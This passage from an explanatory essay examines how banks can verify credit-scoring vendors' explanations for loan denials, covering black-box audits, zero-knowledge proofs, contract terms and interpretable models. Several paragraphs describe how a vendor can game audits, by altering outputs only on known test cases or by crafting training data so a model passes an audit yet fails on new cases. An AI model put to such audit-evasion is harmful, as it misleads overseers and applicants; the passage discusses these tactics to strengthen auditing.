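The deception can be detected only by comparing several decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan look for pairs of applicants who match on every factor the company admits to using but get different decisions. To see how hard these pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on German credit records and treated four features as hidden: employment, age, a combined feature for sex and marital status, and whether the applicant was a foreigner. Replacing all four with another person's values changed the decision in 4.25 percent of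 tests, while replacing only the combined feature changed it in 0.27 percent.

At those rates, a tester who wants a 99 percent chance of finding at least one pair needs 107 tests when all four features change and 1,704 when only the sex and marital status feature changes. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, but those figures correspond to a 99.9 percent chance. An applicant can't run that many tests. A bank with query access easily can, unless the vendor adds the hidden factor from its own records, in which case the bank can't vary it.

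Their test is also stricter than American law. They assume that the stated reasons would lead to a refusal every time, so approving one applicant to whom the same reasons apply would show that the explanation was a lie. Under American law, the bank can truthfully tell Ruth in a denial letter that her balances and her job were the principal reasons and still approve someone with the same balances and job whose other factors are better. This looser standard doesn't make a single letter more trustworthy, because it gives the company even more explanations to choose from.

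Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even many queries aren't enough. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so her findings depend on which ones she thinks of. A developer who knows the test cases can change the model's output on them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who sees only the final output also can't examine the parts of a system separately.

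Casper and colleagues wrote about AI systems in general, notably large generative models. Some advantages they see in full access, such as finding harmful abilities that a model doesn't normally display, hardly matter for a credit model with 10 factors. But their point about separate parts applies to lending. The score, the automatic refusal rules, the program that picks the codes and the letter template can each go wrong, and a bank that sees a wrong phrase in a letter needs to know which one to fix.

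"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" also recommends "outside-the-box" access, which covers documentation, source code, data and the developer's own test results. For denial letters, this may be more useful than the model's internal numbers. The bank could learn things from a few pages on the reference group, the grouping of inputs and the dates of each version that it couldn't learn from any number of queries. If the vendor replaced the model in June, queries in July can't show why the old version refused an applicant in May.

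The documentation should also explain why the vendor made those choices. Shanklin and colleagues recommend this for any test of faithfulness, so that others can judge whether the test suits its purpose. For example, a bank that reads "we compare with the 75th percentile of all applicants because our first customer asked for it" can ask whether that comparison suits its own lending.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

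Cryptography can let an outsider check a calculation without seeing the model. The vendor first publishes a commitment, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the model but prevents the vendor from later substituting a different one. With each explanation, the vendor sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the recipient verify that the explanation came from the committed model by the stated method, without learning anything else about the model.

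*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for LIME, which fits a simple formula to the scores of many altered applications. The customer and the company each contribute a random number to the choice of altered applications, so the company can't pick a set that gives a convenient answer. With 300 altered applications, a proof took up to 1.5 minutes to produce on a powerful server and 0.12 seconds to check. A version that first searches for a nearby point where the decision changes took almost five minutes. The neural networks tested had only two layers of 16 units, so a proof for a lender's model could take much longer.

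A valid proof shows that the company ran LIME correctly, but LIME's answer can still be poor. In the FinRegLab study, LIME was barely better than chance on one test of the complex models, and a proof would still be valid for those reasons. A proof for baseline Shapley might be more useful to a lender and need not be slower. With six factors and four references, baseline Shapley needs 256 scores, fewer than the LIME test used, and it doesn't need random sampling.

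Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still train the model itself to produce innocent explanations for biased decisions. Preventing that requires a proof of how the company trained the model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) provides such a proof for XGBoost, popular software for gradient-boosted models. A vendor can prove that it trained its model by running the standard procedure on a committed set of data, without revealing the model or the data.

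The test used about 30,000 records of credit card customers. For a model with 100 trees, the proof took 22 minutes over a fast local network and 38 minutes over a slower connection, and the two sides exchanged 61 gigabytes of data. A vendor would need to do this only once for each version of its model, so the time is not a major obstacle. But the proof is interactive, so it convinces only the party that takes part. The vendor would have to repeat it for every bank or find one validator that all the banks trust.

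A vendor can also follow the training procedure honestly but rig the training data. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a company that knows the audit data in advance can design its training data so that the model passes the audit but fails on new cases. In one of their attacks, the model passed with over 99 percent accuracy on the audit data but was less than 30 percent accurate on new data of the same kind. They conclude that the audit data must be independent of the model and its training data. A bank can do this without cryptography by keeping its test applications secret until the vendor has fixed a version of the model, and by using new applications for the next test.

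Even a complete set of proofs would not show that Ruth's credit file is correct, that the reference suits a denial letter, or that the bank printed the right phrase for each code. For now, most banks would probably gain more from a well-written contract.

### Vendors' objections and what a contract can settle

Vendors have good reasons to limit access, since the model is often their main asset and query access may be enough to copy it. The 102,400 calls for Ruth would give the bank slightly more scored records than Sudjianto and Burakov used to train their model. These records would all be mixtures of Ruth and 100 other people, so a copy trained on them would score most applicants badly. With the records from a few hundred refusals, though, the bank could probably build a good imitation.

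The contract can forbid the bank from training a model on the results, and sampling reduces the number of calls the bank needs to make. Running the tests inside the vendor's system is safer. Casper and colleagues describe a form of access in which an auditor can run any test on a system but can't copy its parameters. Ruth's bank could send in her application and its references, and software inside the vendor's system would return only each factor's share of the gap. Someone independent would have to inspect that software, or the bank would be trusting the vendor again.

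An independent validator could do this for many lenders. Casper and colleagues suggest secure research environments and legal safeguards that other industries already use in audits. For example, the validator could read the code and documentation in a secure room and leave without a copy. They also insist that auditors disclose what access they had, because "independently validated" might mean that someone examined the whole model or ran a few hundred queries. A validator paid by the vendor has a reason to be lenient, so the lenders should choose the validator if they can.

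If the reference applicants are other lenders' customers, the vendor can't give their files to Ruth's bank for security reasons. Instead, the bank can supply its own approved applicants, or the vendor can run the comparison itself and release only the averages.

The fear that applicants will game the model is a weaker objection to giving the bank access. An applicant who knows that balances matter might move her debt to a card the bank can't see and look less risky than she is. But the bank would lose money from this, so it has every reason to prevent it. The bank also has to name the principal factors in its denial letters, whatever the vendor prefers.

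If the vendor accepts the idea in principle, the bank can ask for specific terms.

| Contract term | What the bank can do with it |
|---|---|
| A log of the inputs, score, codes and model version for each decision | Reconstruct a refusal that an applicant disputes |
| A written description of the references, the groups of inputs and the method | Decide whether the codes suit its letters |
| A test interface that accepts edited applications | Check the codes before and after each update |
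| Advance notice of changes to the model, the codes or the averages | Compare old and new codes for the same refusals |
| Escrow of every version | Rerun an old version after the vendor has replaced it or gone out of business |

In escrow, a neutral company stores a copy of the model and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy or a court order. This protects the vendor's secrets well, but a stored model that nobody has tried to run may not work when the bank needs it. The escrow company should therefore score a few old applications with each new version and confirm that the results match. The logs and stored versions should be kept for at least five years, since applicants generally have that long to sue under ECOA.

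A small bank may not have the bargaining power to get all of this. The log and the notice of changes are probably the easiest terms to get, because they require little work from the vendor and reveal almost nothing about how the model works. But to check whether a code is right, the bank also needs the test interface, even a limited one. With 3,000 calls a month, the bank could run the three-call quick test on 1,000 letters, or a full sample of 200 runs on one letter and the quick test on more than 300 others.

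### Buying an interpretable model

The bank could avoid much of this trouble by buying an interpretable model, one that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasoned that an explanation that always matched a complex model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. She also argued that interpretable models can often predict about as well as complex ones on tables of meaningful data.

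The first argument applies better to LIME, which approximates the model with a simple formula, than to baseline Shapley, which uses the model's own scores. Baseline Shapley's shares can be exactly right for the chosen reference, but they leave out a lot about how the model behaves.

Rudin counted a model as a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. A scorecard with a hidden points table would be no easier for Ruth's bank to check than a neural network, so the bank would have to insist on seeing the table.

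The bank would give up the ability to treat the same fact differently in different records. Sudjianto and Burakov explain that a conventional scorecard values each category by how common it is among people who defaulted compared with people who didn't. Utilization of 85 percent therefore gets the same value in a 15-year file without late payments as in a two-year file with several recent ones. In their simulation, the effect of a short credit history reversed when utilization was high. Among applicants for whom the age of the file provided substantial evidence, the conventional values pointed in the right direction only 28 percent of the time. They deliberately built this reversal into the data, so the figure shows how badly a scorecard can fail but doesn't measure typical performance.

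The FinRegLab study gives a better idea of the difference on real credit records. Its complex models ranked pairs of borrowers correctly 4 to 7 percentage points more often than its simpler ones. This gap probably overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, because the complex models also had far more features. Part of their advantage may come from the extra data, which a readable model could use too. Also, one of the simpler models was a small neural network, which nobody could read like a scorecard.

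A vendor can also build a gradient-boosted model in which each tree uses only one factor. The trees for each factor add up to a single curve, which the bank can read like a points table with very fine steps. If two factors matter mainly in combination, the vendor can add a table for that pair, and the letter can describe the combination. Such a model captures more than a scorecard, and the bank can see every joint effect in it.

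The choice between a readable model and a complex one depends partly on money. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a year and loses $3,000 on each default. If a readable model raised the default rate by 0.3 percentage points, the bank would have 30 more defaults and lose another $90,000 a year. It would have to compare that with the cost of checking a complex model's reasons, which includes the $15,000 for sampled letters, staff, validators and the risk of a lawsuit. The bank can estimate the difference in defaults by scoring its old loans with both models, although it has repayment records only for people it approved.

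Applicants also have an interest in accuracy, because a less accurate model refuses more people who would have repaid, and a correct explanation does little to make up for that. But if the two models predict about equally well on the bank's own loans, there seems to be little reason for the bank to buy the one it can't inspect.

Even with a readable model, the bank would have to choose whom to compare Ruth with, since both of her original lists came from a scorecard. But with the points table and its own applicants' records, it could see which list it was sending her and change the comparison without asking the vendor.
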